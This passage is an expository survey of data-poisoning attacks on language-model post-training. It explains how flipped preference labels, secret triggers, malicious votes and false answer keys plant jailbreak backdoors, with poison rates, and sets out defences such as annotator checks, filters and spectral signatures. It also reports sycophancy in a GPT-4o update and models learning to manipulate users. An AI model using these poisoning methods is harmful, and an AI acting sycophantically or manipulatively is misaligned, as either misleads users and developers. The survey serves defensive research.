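An annotator who compares answers has less control over a model than a customer who uploads a fine-tuning file. The customer writes the answers that the model will imitate, while the annotator only picks between two answers, usually both written by a model. But developers use these choices to teach models to refuse harmful requests, and they often hire outsiders to make them, so a dishonest annotator can corrupt the data meant to make the model safe.

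### How flipped labels change a score

Suppose annotators prefer the refusal in 90 of 100 comparisons between a refusal and a harmful answer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model fits these choices best when it scores the refusal log(90/10) ≈ 2.2 points higher than the harmful answer.

Training reaches this lead through small adjustments. The loss for one comparison is −log *P*, where *P* is the probability that the reward model assigns to the recorded choice, so each comparison pushes the lead towards its own label with strength 1 − *P*. At a lead of 2.2, the 90 labels for the refusal push it up by 0.1 each and the 10 labels against push it down by 0.9 each, so the total pushes cancel.

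If an attacker flips 20 of the 90 labels that favor the harmless answer, that answer's lead in score falls to log(70/30) ≈ 0.85. The attacker would have to flip more than 40 of the 100 labels to give the harmful answer the higher score.

With a trigger, the attacker needs to poison far fewer comparisons. In a dataset of 1,000 comparisons, the attacker puts a secret phrase in ten prompts and labels the harmful answer as preferred in each. No honest comparison contains the phrase, so little in the data counteracts what the reward model learns about it. If training stops when the reward model scores the harmful answer 2.2 points above the refusal on prompts with the phrase, it still scores the refusal 2.2 points higher on all other prompts.

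Reinforcement learning then passes the error on to the assistant. The usual method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), rewards high-scoring answers but penalises the assistant for moving away from its starting point. If training reached the best possible trade-off, the result would be

new odds of complying = old odds × exp[(score of harmful answer − score of refusal) / β]

where β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the assistant complies with 2% of harmful requests beforehand. With β = 1, it will comply with 0.2% of ordinary harmful requests and about 16% of those with the phrase. With β = 0.5, the second figure is 62%. The same corrupted reward model can thus produce quite different assistants.

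In practice, training doesn't always reach this optimum, because it scores only the answers that the assistant writes. If the assistant never complies, training can't reinforce compliance, even though complying would earn a high score.

### A malicious annotator

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tested this kind of attack on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights, which are now old. Their attacker is an annotator who writes harmful requests containing a secret trigger and marks the more harmful of a model's two answers to each as better. He wants the finished assistant to comply with any harmful request that includes the trigger, even on subjects he never wrote about.

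Hiring annotators would have cost too much, so the team simulated the attacker with a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons. They added the trigger to a random share of the prompts and swapped the labels. The table shows how often the resulting reward models scored the original annotator's preferred answer higher.

| Poison rate (share of comparisons) | 7 billion weights, no trigger | 7 billion, trigger | 13 billion, no trigger | 13 billion, trigger |
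|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

About 212 poisoned comparisons, or 0.5%, were enough to make both reward models favour the more harmful answer on most prompts containing the trigger. Accuracy without the trigger hardly changed, so a developer who checked it would not notice the poisoning.

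The team then trained assistants with PPO on these scores. A clean reward model scored the assistants' answers to 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger. The backdoor appeared in both sizes of assistant only when the attacker had poisoned about 5% of the comparisons, or some 2,100. That is ten times as many as it took to corrupt the reward model.

### Why the assistant needs more poison than the reward model

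Part of the gap comes from what counts as a corrupted reward model. Random guessing would score 50%, so 42.5% is only a mild lean towards harmful answers. Completely reversing the choices of a model that is right 73% of the time would give 27%, and the smaller reward model gets close to that at a 5% poison rate. The reward models also became more confident in their wrong choices as the poison rate rose. At a 0.5% poison rate, the assistant gets a weak and inconsistent signal.

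The attacker also loses influence once reinforcement learning starts, because he can't write the assistant's answers and the reward model now labels them. His prompts matter only because the developer reuses them at this stage. At a poison rate of 0.5%, the trigger appears in about 212 prompts. A well-behaved assistant will answer few of them harmfully, so it rarely receives the corrupted reward.

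Two further tests fit this explanation. At a poison rate of 3%, PPO produced the backdoor after two passes through the prompts but not after one. Poisoning only prompts about murder also worked at 3%, though the backdoor then generalised poorly to other subjects.

Rando and Tramèr suggest another reason, that this kind of training tolerates wrong labels because honest annotators often disagree. That may be true in general, but it doesn't explain the gap very well, because the reward model learns directly from the disputed labels and was still the easier of the two to corrupt.

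They also conclude from the two-pass test that the poison rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts seen in training, since two passes at 3% had less effect than one at 5%. But the second pass only repeated the same prompts. All their runs used one dataset of fixed size, so they can't separate the rate from the count the way Souly and colleagues did for pretraining.

### Two very different results for DPO

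Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) reported in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* that poison reaches the assistant more easily with DPO, as might be expected because DPO has no reward model. They reported that poisoning 0.5% of the data is enough. They used the same Anthropic comparisons and three models with about 7 billion weights, all from before 2025.

The 0.5% figure is for an attacker who first trains a model on the clean dataset and then poisons the comparisons that model is most confident about. An attacker who poisons comparisons at random has to poison 4% to 5% of them for DPO, much as for PPO. The table gives results for Llama 2, with GPT-4 rating the harmfulness of triggered answers from 1 to 5.

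| Poison rate (share of comparisons) | Random, 2 passes | Selected, 2 passes | Random, 5 passes | Selected, 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 1.79 | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.09 | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.50 | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 3.98 | 2.93 | 4.32 |

After five training passes, poisoning a selected 0.5% of comparisons did as much damage as poisoning a random 4%. After two passes, the selected 0.5% did almost no damage. With Mistral, another of the three models, poisoning a selected 0.5% had only a modest effect even after five passes, while poisoning 1% had a large effect.

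An ordinary annotator couldn't carry out this attack, because he sees only his own comparisons and can't change anyone else's, but someone who edits and republishes a public preference dataset could. The attacker would also need to know which model the developer will train, because the most useful comparisons differ between models. Those for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral or Gemma, while Mistral and Gemma had 22% of theirs in common.

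Without a trigger, the attack had to poison 25% of the comparisons even with selection, and 50% without it. The toy reward model above behaves similarly because honest labels on the same kind of prompt counteract the false ones.

In 2026, Wu and colleagues found a much weaker effect with far more poison. They ran one pass of DPO on comparisons, 10% of which were poisoned to make models express a negative view of AI whenever a prompt concerned AI. The attack success rate rose from 1% to 30% in Pythia-2.8B and from 1% to 7% in Qwen2.5-7B.

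Yet the models had learned the poisoned comparisons almost perfectly. After training, Pythia assigned a higher probability to the planted answer than to the other answer in 98.7% of the poisoned pairs, up from 6.5%. For Qwen, the share rose from 1.3% to 99.6%.

The two facts are compatible because DPO rewards only the change in one answer's likelihood relative to the other's. If the planted answer becomes ten times less likely and the other answer a thousand times less likely, the pair still counts as learned. Wu and colleagues suggest this relative objective as a possible explanation.

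That can't be the whole explanation, since Pathmanathan and colleagues used the same objective. The number of passes probably matters a lot, because their 0.5% attack had little effect after two passes. They also attached a fixed string to the prompts, which is easier to recognise than a topic. Finally, they asked for something the models could already do. Base models readily give harmful answers until training discourages it, whereas few models volunteer an opinion of AI.

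The measures differ too. A rise in the average rating from about 2.3 to 3.4 could mean that some answers became very harmful or that most became slightly worse, so it doesn't translate into an attack success rate. Running both planted behaviours through the same number of passes and counting successes the same way could settle much of this.

### What theory says about flipped labels

In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) analyse an attacker who can only flip labels in an existing dataset and wants the trained model's behaviour to match a chosen target as closely as possible. "Offline" means that the developer collects all the comparisons before training starts.

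The central result is that flipping a label changes the push on the model's weights by a fixed amount, whatever the model has learned so far. In the toy example, when the refusal leads by 2.2, flipping a label turns an upward push of 0.1 into a downward push of 0.9, a change of 1. When the two answers are level, it turns an upward push of 0.5 into a downward push of 0.5, also a change of 1. The attacker then has to find a set of flips whose fixed changes add up to the change he needs.

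This gives a minimum number of flips for hitting the target exactly:

flips ≥ ‖*g*‖ / (2β)

Here *g* is the total push that the clean data would exert on a model that already behaved as the attacker wants, and ‖*g*‖ is its size. The harder the honest comparisons would pull the model back, the more labels he must flip. The team also proves that no attack with *K* flips can succeed if

‖*g*‖ > √*K* × ‖*V*‖

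where ‖*V*‖ measures how strongly the individual pushes can reinforce each other. For one of their search methods, they prove that it finds the right flips if a small successful set exists and the pushes point in sufficiently different directions.

Since *g* adds up the pushes from all the comparisons, doubling the dataset with similar comparisons should roughly double the minimum number of flips. Yang and colleagues cite earlier theory by Nika and colleagues that reached the same conclusion for attackers who add comparisons. So an attacker who wants to change a model's general behaviour probably has to poison a fixed share of the data rather than a fixed number of comparisons. A backdoor with a secret trigger may be an exception, because honest comparisons hardly push against it.

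The results hold for log-linear models, which learn weights for a fixed list of features. A real language model also learns the features themselves, so the effect of flipping a comparison depends on what the model has already learned. The results also assume that the attacker can see the whole dataset and that a successful attack exists.

The experiments are correspondingly small. The team took 50 comparisons from a public dataset, flipped seven to create a target, and checked whether their two methods could find those seven, which both did. They repeated the test on 401 comparisons with ten flips, using only the faster method. These tests confirm the mathematics, but each was built to have a solution, so they don't show how often a real attacker would find one.

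### Poison in more than one stage

Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoned both supervised fine-tuning and preference training in the same model. They used Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The backdoor again made the model comply with harmful requests.

Supervised fine-tuning alone was enough to plant the backdoor. The training file had 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught refusals, and poisoning 90 of those refusals (2%) produced an attack success rate above 90%. Training the model afterward with DPO or PPO on clean data cut that rate to nearly zero.

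This seems to contradict Hu and colleagues, who found that clean DPO barely changed a backdoor from pretraining. The difference is probably due to the planted behaviour. Sanderson and colleagues followed the poison with comparisons that taught the model to avoid harmful answers, the opposite of what the backdoor did. Hu and colleagues' DPO data also favoured safer answers, but presumably contained little about the one command the attacker had planted.

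However, clean DPO did not completely erase the backdoor. The table shows results for the smallest Qwen model when the attacker also poisoned the comparisons.

| Poisoned refusals in supervised fine-tuning | Poisoned comparisons in DPO | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues present the combination of 0.5% and 1% as a better way to poison a total of 1.5%, but the percentages refer to datasets of different sizes. 0.5% of the refusals is about 22 examples, while 0.5% of the Anthropic comparisons is about 210. The split attack therefore needs roughly 450 poisoned items instead of 640, even though both attacks are counted as 1.5%.

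With PPO, poisoning either 5% of the comparisons or the fine-tuning file alone left the attack success rate near zero. Poisoning both worked on the larger models but not on the smallest one. This is consistent with the idea that an assistant must give harmful answers before it can be rewarded for them. The poisoned fine-tuning makes it give some, and the corrupted reward model then reinforces them.

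The order of the stages also mattered. Clean DPO between the poisoned fine-tuning and the poisoned PPO largely suppressed the backdoor, and the later poison couldn't revive it. But a backdoor planted during DPO survived into PPO.

The study calls the weakness of each separate attack a "single-attacker illusion" and recommends testing the whole pipeline instead of each stage. The recommendation is sound, but the combined attacks share a trigger, so their results apply to one attacker with access to both datasets or two attackers who coordinate. When the team gave each stage its own trigger, as attackers who weren't coordinating would, the triggers worked separately. The DPO trigger had a strong effect, the fine-tuning trigger had a weak one, and using both had about the same effect as using the DPO trigger alone.

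### Rewards that use no preference labels

Reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards has no annotators to corrupt. Sanderson and colleagues exclude it from their experiments because they consider it "essentially robust to preference data poisoning by construction". They are referring to GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the model answers the same problem several times, a fixed rule scores the answers, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

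An attacker can poison the reward even when training uses no preference labels. If a rule compares answers with a key, errors planted in the key make the rewards wrong. Developers download problem sets just as they download fine-tuning data, so an attacker could tamper with the answers in them. Whoever writes the tests that check a model's code could also corrupt them. Where no fixed rule exists, a language model often grades the answers, and it may itself have been trained on poisoned data.

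Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem eight times, giving the right answer seven times and a wrong answer once. With a correct answer key, the right attempts score 1 and the wrong one scores 0. The average is 7/8, so training slightly raises the probability of each right attempt (+1/8) and strongly lowers that of the wrong one (−7/8). If an attacker has put that wrong answer in the key, training instead strongly raises the probability of the wrong attempt (+7/8) and slightly lowers that of each right one (−1/8). If none of the eight attempts matches the false key, they all score 0, which is also the average, so the problem has no effect on training.

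An attacker can therefore reinforce only what the model already does sometimes. This makes it hard to teach a secret command this way, but much easier to encourage an ordinary bad habit, such as writing insecure code that passes its tests. It also suggests that, as with PPO, a false answer key would be most effective in a model that someone had already poisoned at an earlier stage.

Experiments have tested related cases. Blagoev and colleagues (2025), whom Sanderson and colleagues cite as an exception, poisoned GRPO in a decentralised system where strangers' computers generate the answers. The attacker supplies answers but doesn't change the rule that scores them, so a company that runs its own training can avoid the problem. In 2026, Roesner and Kohno poisoned a benchmark that a coding agent used to improve itself. According to Wu and colleagues, the agent began to write vulnerable code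 because its instructions and surrounding software had changed, while the model's weights stayed the same. The result supports the idea that a poisoned test can steer whatever is optimised against it, but it doesn't measure how much poison is needed to change a model's weights through a rule-based reward.

Nobody can prove that an annotator's preference was wrong, so a poisoned comparison is harder to detect than a false answer key, which a developer can check by solving a sample of the problems again.

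### Who writes the prompts and who labels the answers

Developers can't protect preference data by deleting harmful text. As Rando and Tramèr point out, comparisons that teach a model to refuse have to include harmful requests and harmful answers.

Changing how the work is divided looks more promising. In the Anthropic dataset, the same person wrote the prompt and chose between the answers, and Rando and Tramèr suggest giving these jobs to different people. If the developer supplies the prompts, an annotator cannot insert a trigger and is left with attacks that don't use one, which required poisoning at least 25% of the comparisons in the DPO experiments. Using new prompts for reinforcement learning should also help. The attack on PPO relies on the developer reusing the annotators' prompts, and with new ones the trigger would never appear while the assistant is being trained on rewards.

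Having several people label each comparison would also weaken the attack, but how much depends on how often honest annotators agree. Suppose the majority of three annotators decides, and one of the three is the attacker. If each honest annotator picks the safer answer with probability *p*, that answer wins only when both of them pick it, which has probability *p*². This is 81% when *p* = 0.9 and 49% when *p* = 0.7. Agreement on this kind of data is fairly low, so some comparisons would need more than three annotators.

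A cheaper option is to label only a sample twice and look for annotators who disagree with others unusually often. Suppose honest annotators agree 75% of the time. An annotator who supplies a tenth of the data would have to falsify half their labels to poison 5% of the total, and their agreement rate would fall to 50%. A few hundred double-labelled comparisons would reveal that. To poison 0.5% of the total, they would falsify only one label in 20, and their agreement rate would fall to 72.5%, a drop the same sample would probably not reveal.

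Some developers might instead train several reward models and distrust any score on which they disagree. Splitting the comparisons among the models by annotator is better than splitting them at random, which would achieve little because each model would get the same poison rate. With ten models, an attacker responsible for 0.5% of all comparisons would supply 5% of one model's data and corrupt that model thoroughly, but the other nine would outvote it. However, each model would learn from only a tenth of the data and would probably be less accurate. Rando and Tramèr assumed a developer with no quality checks, so they did not test any of these precautions.

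### Searching for poisoned comparisons

Pathmanathan and colleagues tried several statistical filters on datasets in which 5% of the comparisons were poisoned. Two came from research on image classifiers, where poisoned examples tend to stand apart from clean ones in the activations they produce or the weight changes they cause. The poisoned comparisons did not stand apart in this way in the language models. The few groups that were mostly poisoned held between one and five comparisons each.

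Removing the 10% of comparisons that the model predicted worst also missed most of the poison. Removing the 10% that it predicted best caught about 60% of the selected poisoned comparisons, but worked poorly against random ones. Wu and colleagues saw the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, where the poisoned examples were the easy ones. Catching 60% would still leave a poison rate of about 2.2%, well above the 0.5% at which the selected attack began to work.

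*SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines the reward model's activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks them down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as discriminatory content. The paper selects 32 features related to safety and scores each comparison by how much safer the preferred answer's features are than the rejected answer's.

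They tested the scores on about 102,000 comparisons and on reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights. Removing the 4% of comparisons with the lowest scores raised the larger model's accuracy on safety questions from 94.9% to 96.5%, and the smaller one's from 92.3% to 94.2%. Removing a random 4% instead resulted in 94.3% for the larger model and 93.0% for the smaller. Removing more than 4% of the lowest-scoring comparisons didn't improve accuracy further, presumably because it also discarded useful borderline cases.

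An attacker can use the same scores to choose which comparisons to flip. Flipping the 5% with the highest scores cut the larger model's accuracy on safety to 75.1%, while its accuracy on ordinary chat stayed at about 90%. Flipping 5% at random reduced safety accuracy only to 93.9%. This attack used no trigger, so a developer who tested for safety would notice the drop.

Shi and colleagues tested the removal method only on the original data, not on comparisons they had poisoned. It should work well against their own attack, because swapping the two answers in a comparison reverses the sign of its score. The comparisons with the highest scores would therefore drop to the bottom of the ranking and be removed first. This assumes the developer computes the scores with a reward model that the poison hasn't changed. Comparisons flipped at random would be harder to find, because many have scores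 near zero and would stay in the middle of the ranking.

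## User ratings as a training signal

A company that pays annotators can test them, give the same comparison to two people and stop hiring those who do bad work. It has much less control over users who rate a chatbot's answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Anyone with an account can vote, and one person can open several accounts. The voter also writes the prompt, so the developer can't follow Rando and Tramèr's advice to have different people write the prompts and judge the answers. Training the main model on ratings also changes it for every user, whereas a customer's fine-tuning file changes only that customer's copy.

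Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016, may be an early case of users teaching a chatbot. Microsoft soon took it offline after it posted offensive messages, and apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). The company blamed a coordinated attack but didn't explain how it worked. Many people believe, as PCWorld reported, that Tay learned phrases users told it to repeat, but it may only have repeated them.

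### How a reaction becomes a reward

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how Meta trained on reactions to its Meta AI chatbot. Users could hold a finger on an answer and choose a heart, which they did for about 0.1% of answers. The team trained a small Llama model on a million answers and the conversations before them to predict the probability that an answer would get a heart. That probability became one reward in reinforcement learning, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety based on expert annotators' judgements.

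Because hearts are rare, the team raised their share of the training data to 10%. This helps the reward model learn, but it gives each heart about a hundred times its natural weight. The 100,000 hearts in the dataset would normally be spread across some 100 million answers. An attacker's 200 hearts would be 0.0002% of those answers but 0.02% of the training examples.

The reward model sometimes penalised proper refusals because users rarely give them a heart reaction. Filtering the reactions with a simple safety classifier barely helped, so the team kept the adversarial reactions and relied on the separate safety reward to offset them. The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

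Meta then tried two versions on real users, with at least a million prompts for each. With a weight of 0.1 on hearts, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7% and the helpfulness score fell by 4%. With a weight of 0.3, the rate of hearts rose by 28% and the helpfulness score fell by 16%. The answers became more cheerful, and the second version also began to say goodbye needlessly, because users often give hearts to closing messages. "Bye" appeared in 2.8% of its answers, compared with 0.7% for the version trained without hearts.

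### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar change reached ChatGPT's users on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed its system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, which took about a day.

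The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that votes can favour agreeable answers and that adding them, together with other changes, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an invented example, a frank answer scores one point higher than a flattering one on the main reward but two points lower on user votes. If votes have a weight of 0.3, the frank answer leads by 1 − (0.3 × 2) = 0.4. At a weight of 0.6, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, and training starts to reinforce flattery.

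OpenAI did not publish the weights it gave its reward signals or a test of the same update without the votes. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The votes probably contributed, but it is less certain that they were the main cause. Meta's experiment is better evidence because the versions it compared differed only in the weight given to hearts.

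Users voted for answers they liked, and nobody was trying to plant a behaviour, so none of this was data poisoning. But the episode suggests that votes can change a large commercial model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI's standard tests of the update looked good before release, but none measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, while a small group of users in a trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which the model had been trained to earn, so it was a poor check on the model's behaviour.

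OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let problems of personality, reliability or deception block a release even when its metrics looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but it didn't say it would stop training on votes.

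### What a malicious voter can teach

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) tested whether one user could deliberately change a model. Their attacker can only write prompts and vote on the model's answers. The attacker prompts the model so that it sometimes produces a false statement, then votes for the answers that contain it. Training on those votes makes the model more likely to produce the statement, including in reply to ordinary questions.

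The experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model from 2023. The team trained it with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single rated answers instead of the pairs that DPO needs. The loss for one rating is

1 − σ(*f* × β × [*r*(*x*, *y*) − *z*₀(*x*)])

Here *f* is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, *r* is the logarithm of how many times likelier the answer has become since training began, *z*₀ measures the model's overall drift, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss starts at 0.5. With β = 0.1 and no drift, making an upvoted answer ten times as likely lowers the loss to about 0.44. If the user had downvoted the answer, the same change would raise the loss to about 0.56.

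In the first test, 200 of the 2,000 ratings in the training data (10%) were malicious. The malicious ratings favoured false information about two invented creatures. The team then measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to the false statement in a pair. The share rose from 5% to 51%, or to 65% with a variant that tied the malicious ratings more closely to ordinary questions. It reached 97% when the attacker could also write the answers.

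The team also planted fabricated financial news about subjects the model already knew, such as Apple and the Federal Reserve. With 2,000 ordinary ratings in the data, 1,000 malicious ones raised the model's preference for the false headlines from 27% to 85%. With 10,000 ordinary ratings, the same number raised it from 32% to 73%. The malicious share of the ratings fell from 33% to 9%, but the effect fell only from 58 percentage points to 41. This roughly matches Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. However, the ordinary ratings came from a dataset that Zephyr's developers had already used to train it, and they concerned unrelated subjects, so they did little to train the model against the headlines.

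Votes could also teach a model an insecure coding habit. The share of cases in which the model preferred code that skipped a standard security check rose from at most 3% to 53%. Hilel and colleagues write that a few hundred malicious votes are enough, but the experiment they describe used 2,000 (40% of 5,000 ratings).

A later version of the paper added open-ended questions, with GPT-4o judging the answers. The planted facts and news spread much less to these answers, although the insecure code did spread. DPO also produced a weaker effect than KTO. For the open-ended test, the team cut the learning rate to a fifth to keep the model from collapsing. This raises some doubt about the main results, because the model may have collapsed there too, and a provider would presumably notice a chatbot that could no longer write. The main tests might not have revealed a collapse, since a model that writes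 uselessly can still choose between two given sentences. The general knowledge test, on which the poisoned model scored almost as well as before, was also multiple-choice.

The simulation also gives one attacker a far larger share of the ratings than they would have at a large provider. If a provider trained on ten million ratings, 200 votes would be 0.002% of them, and reaching 10% would take a million votes. If it used only one rating in a hundred, the attacker would have to cast 20,000 votes to get 200 into the data. The team acknowledges that providers may already filter out such votes. It did not test repeated rounds of voting and training, which could either strengthen the false belief or correct it.

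How a provider uses the votes probably matters too. KTO trains the assistant directly on the rated answer. If the provider uses the votes to train a reward model instead, as Meta did, training can reinforce only what the assistant already writes. Meta's method picked the best of four answers to each prompt, and an invented animal would be unlikely to appear in any of them.

### Limits on accounts

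Evidence on account limits comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by visitors' votes. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) found in an offline simulation that about a thousand votes could change the ranking if the site had no protection. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) found that only hundreds of new votes were enough in a simulation built on 1.7 million real ones. Neither study measured the effect of votes on a model's weights.

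The first team worked with the site's developers on defences, including logins and reCAPTCHA, which is meant to tell people from bots. It found that these made an attack substantially more expensive. The second team tested several defences and concluded that the site needed stronger ones. A limit on votes per account also does little unless accounts are hard to get. If a provider counted only ten votes from each account, an attacker could still cast 200 votes with 20 accounts.

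### Weighting votes by trust

A provider can also judge users by the labels they have given. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, tested this at Meta with a small classifier trained on users' labels to recognise unsafe messages. Their method trains the classifier on part of the data, predicts the labels in the rest, and repeats this until it has checked every label. It discards all the data from users who disagree with the predictions too often, then discards individual suspicious labels from the remaining users.

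In these tests, half of the data came from simulated trolls. The table shows the classifier's error rate, which was 4% without trolls or defences.

| What the trolls did | No defence | Removing suspicious labels | Removing suspicious users and labels | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the wrong label 80% of the time | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Did the same on difficult messages | 29% | 18% | 11% | 5% |
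| Called everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Called everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Sent only disguised abuse and called it safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

Using the whole record worked best against most trolls but made things worse against those who sent only disguised abuse. No honest user had labelled similar messages correctly, so the classifier had nothing to compare the trolls' messages with. The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* is in much the same position, because nobody else votes on an invented animal.

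A softer version of the method gives each item the score

α × trust in this item + (1 − α) × average trust in the user's other items

With α = 0.5, an item that scores 70% trustworthy on its own drops to 50% if the same user's other items average 30%. In a test on 527 messages sent to Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot, this method detected trolls better than judging each message alone. But those users had only sent messages, so the test measured how well the method detects rude or nonsensical text rather than malicious votes.

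*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes a more recent method that learns to reverse the votes of raters who consistently mislead. On a simulated robot task where one of four raters was hostile, the method succeeded about 85% of the time, while two older methods stayed close to zero. Four raters with long records are much easier to judge than millions of users who each vote occasionally.

*Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (2026) proves that weighting can't solve the problem if hostile users form the majority on some subjects. The votes alone don't show whether the majority is lying, so the learner needs outside audits. The part of the paper's error bound that depends on audits shrinks with the square root of audit frequency, so halving it takes four times as many audits.

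### Holding votes back for review

A provider could audit a chatbot's ratings by having trusted reviewers check a random sample before training. Holding votes for a few weeks would also give the provider time to notice a burst of similar ones. In the attack by Hilel and colleagues, the false statement comes from the attacker's prompt, so a provider could hold back votes on answers that mostly repeat their prompts. This would also hold back votes from people who ask for proofreading. There seems to be no published test of such a review on chatbot votes. Ju and colleagues suggested letting helpful users judge disputed cases, as Wikipedia's editors do, but didn't try it.

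### Comparing models before and after an update

Meta's reward model predicted well which new models would earn more hearts. Across ten versions, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in live reactions. Han and colleagues therefore recommend using it to block bad releases, together with separate checks for helpfulness, factuality and safety. Those checks are essential because a reward model that had learned from malicious votes would favour the answers the attacker wanted.

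Averages can also hide changes in a model's behaviour that affect few people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. It found that even if only a very small fraction of users reward harmful behaviour, a model may learn to manipulate those users in particular.

A provider can ask the old and new models the same questions and have people read the answers. At OpenAI, expert testers sensed that something was wrong, and Meta's researchers found the needless goodbyes partly by reading conversations. This method is more likely to reveal a change of tone, which appears in a large share of conversations, than a planted claim, which appears only when someone asks about its subject. To find such claims, a provider could question both models about subjects that had attracted unusual clusters of votes, though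 this too appears to be untested.

Outsiders can't judge most of these defences from what the two companies disclosed in 2025. In its two statements, OpenAI confirmed that it used votes both as a reward and in trials of new models, but it didn't give the number of votes or mention account limits or checks for coordinated voting. Meta published the size of its training set and the weight it gave to hearts, and said it had applied no major filtering to the reactions.

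## Filtering data and testing the trained model

A developer who can't choose who supplies the training data can still remove suspicious examples, limit each example's influence, or test the finished model. In their survey of multi-modal models, Li and colleagues sort defences similarly, by whether they act before, during or after training. Each method relies on an assumption about the poison, such as that it looks odd or contains a fixed trigger, and usually fails when that assumption is wrong. In experiments for their survey of fine-tuning, Li and colleagues found that a defence designed for one phase rarely stopped attacks from another.

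### Filters that read the text

The simplest filters apply rules, such as a list of blocked sites, or use a classifier trained to recognise harmful or low-quality text. They depend on the poison having a feature that a developer could name in advance, such as openly harmful answers. A false sentence about a car brand has no such feature. The tests on web-crawl data also showed that the amount of poison that gets through varies greatly between pipelines.

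Deduplication assumes that the attacker repeats the same text. To find near-identical pages, a program can cut each page into overlapping runs of a few words and compute

similarity = runs that occur in both pages / runs that occur in either page

Copies of one page have a similarity close to 100%. If two poisoned pages have 500 runs each and share only a trigger, which accounts for three runs, their similarity is 3/997, or 0.3%. A developer who removes pages above 80% would keep both. The poisoned documents in the 250-document experiments also shared little except the trigger.

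Perplexity filters remove text that a language model predicts poorly. If half of a page's tokens have a perplexity of 20 and the other half are random, with a perplexity of 50,000, the whole page has a perplexity of √(20 × 50,000) = 1,000. That is high enough to stand out, although a harmless price list might stand out too. But ten random tokens on a page of 1,000 raise its perplexity only from 20 to about 21.6. Scoring short stretches of text separately would catch more triggers but cause more false alarms, and it wouldn't help against a trigger that is an ordinary phrase or a topic. In the datasets that Wu and colleagues poisoned, the poison was easier to predict than the clean text.

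Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, looked for triggers by dividing each word's count in a suspect fine-tuning dataset by its count in a reference dataset. A high ratio suggests a possible trigger. They also had a language model read 1,000 examples, list any suspicious themes, and remove the examples that matched. Both methods stopped standard poisoning attacks. However, the word-count method needs a suitable reference dataset. If a medical dataset were compared with a general one, its drug names would look as suspicious as a trigger.

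### Outliers among the activations

Poisoned text that reads normally may still produce unusual activations in a model. Spectral signatures, a method that Tran and colleagues introduced in 2018, gives each example the score

*s*ᵢ = [(*h*ᵢ − μ) · *v*]²

Here *h*ᵢ is the list of activations for example *i*, and μ is the average over all examples. The top singular vector, *v*, is the direction in which the examples vary most around μ. The score is the squared distance from μ along *v*, and the developer removes the examples that score highest.

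Suppose there are ten examples with two activations each. Eight are clean, two at each of the points (0, 2), (0, −2), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and two are poisoned, both at (5, 0). The average is (1, 0), and the examples vary most in their first activation, so *v* = (1, 0). The poisoned examples each score (5 − 1)² = 16, while the clean ones score 0, 1 or 4. Removing the two examples with the highest scores therefore removes both poisoned examples and keeps all the clean ones.

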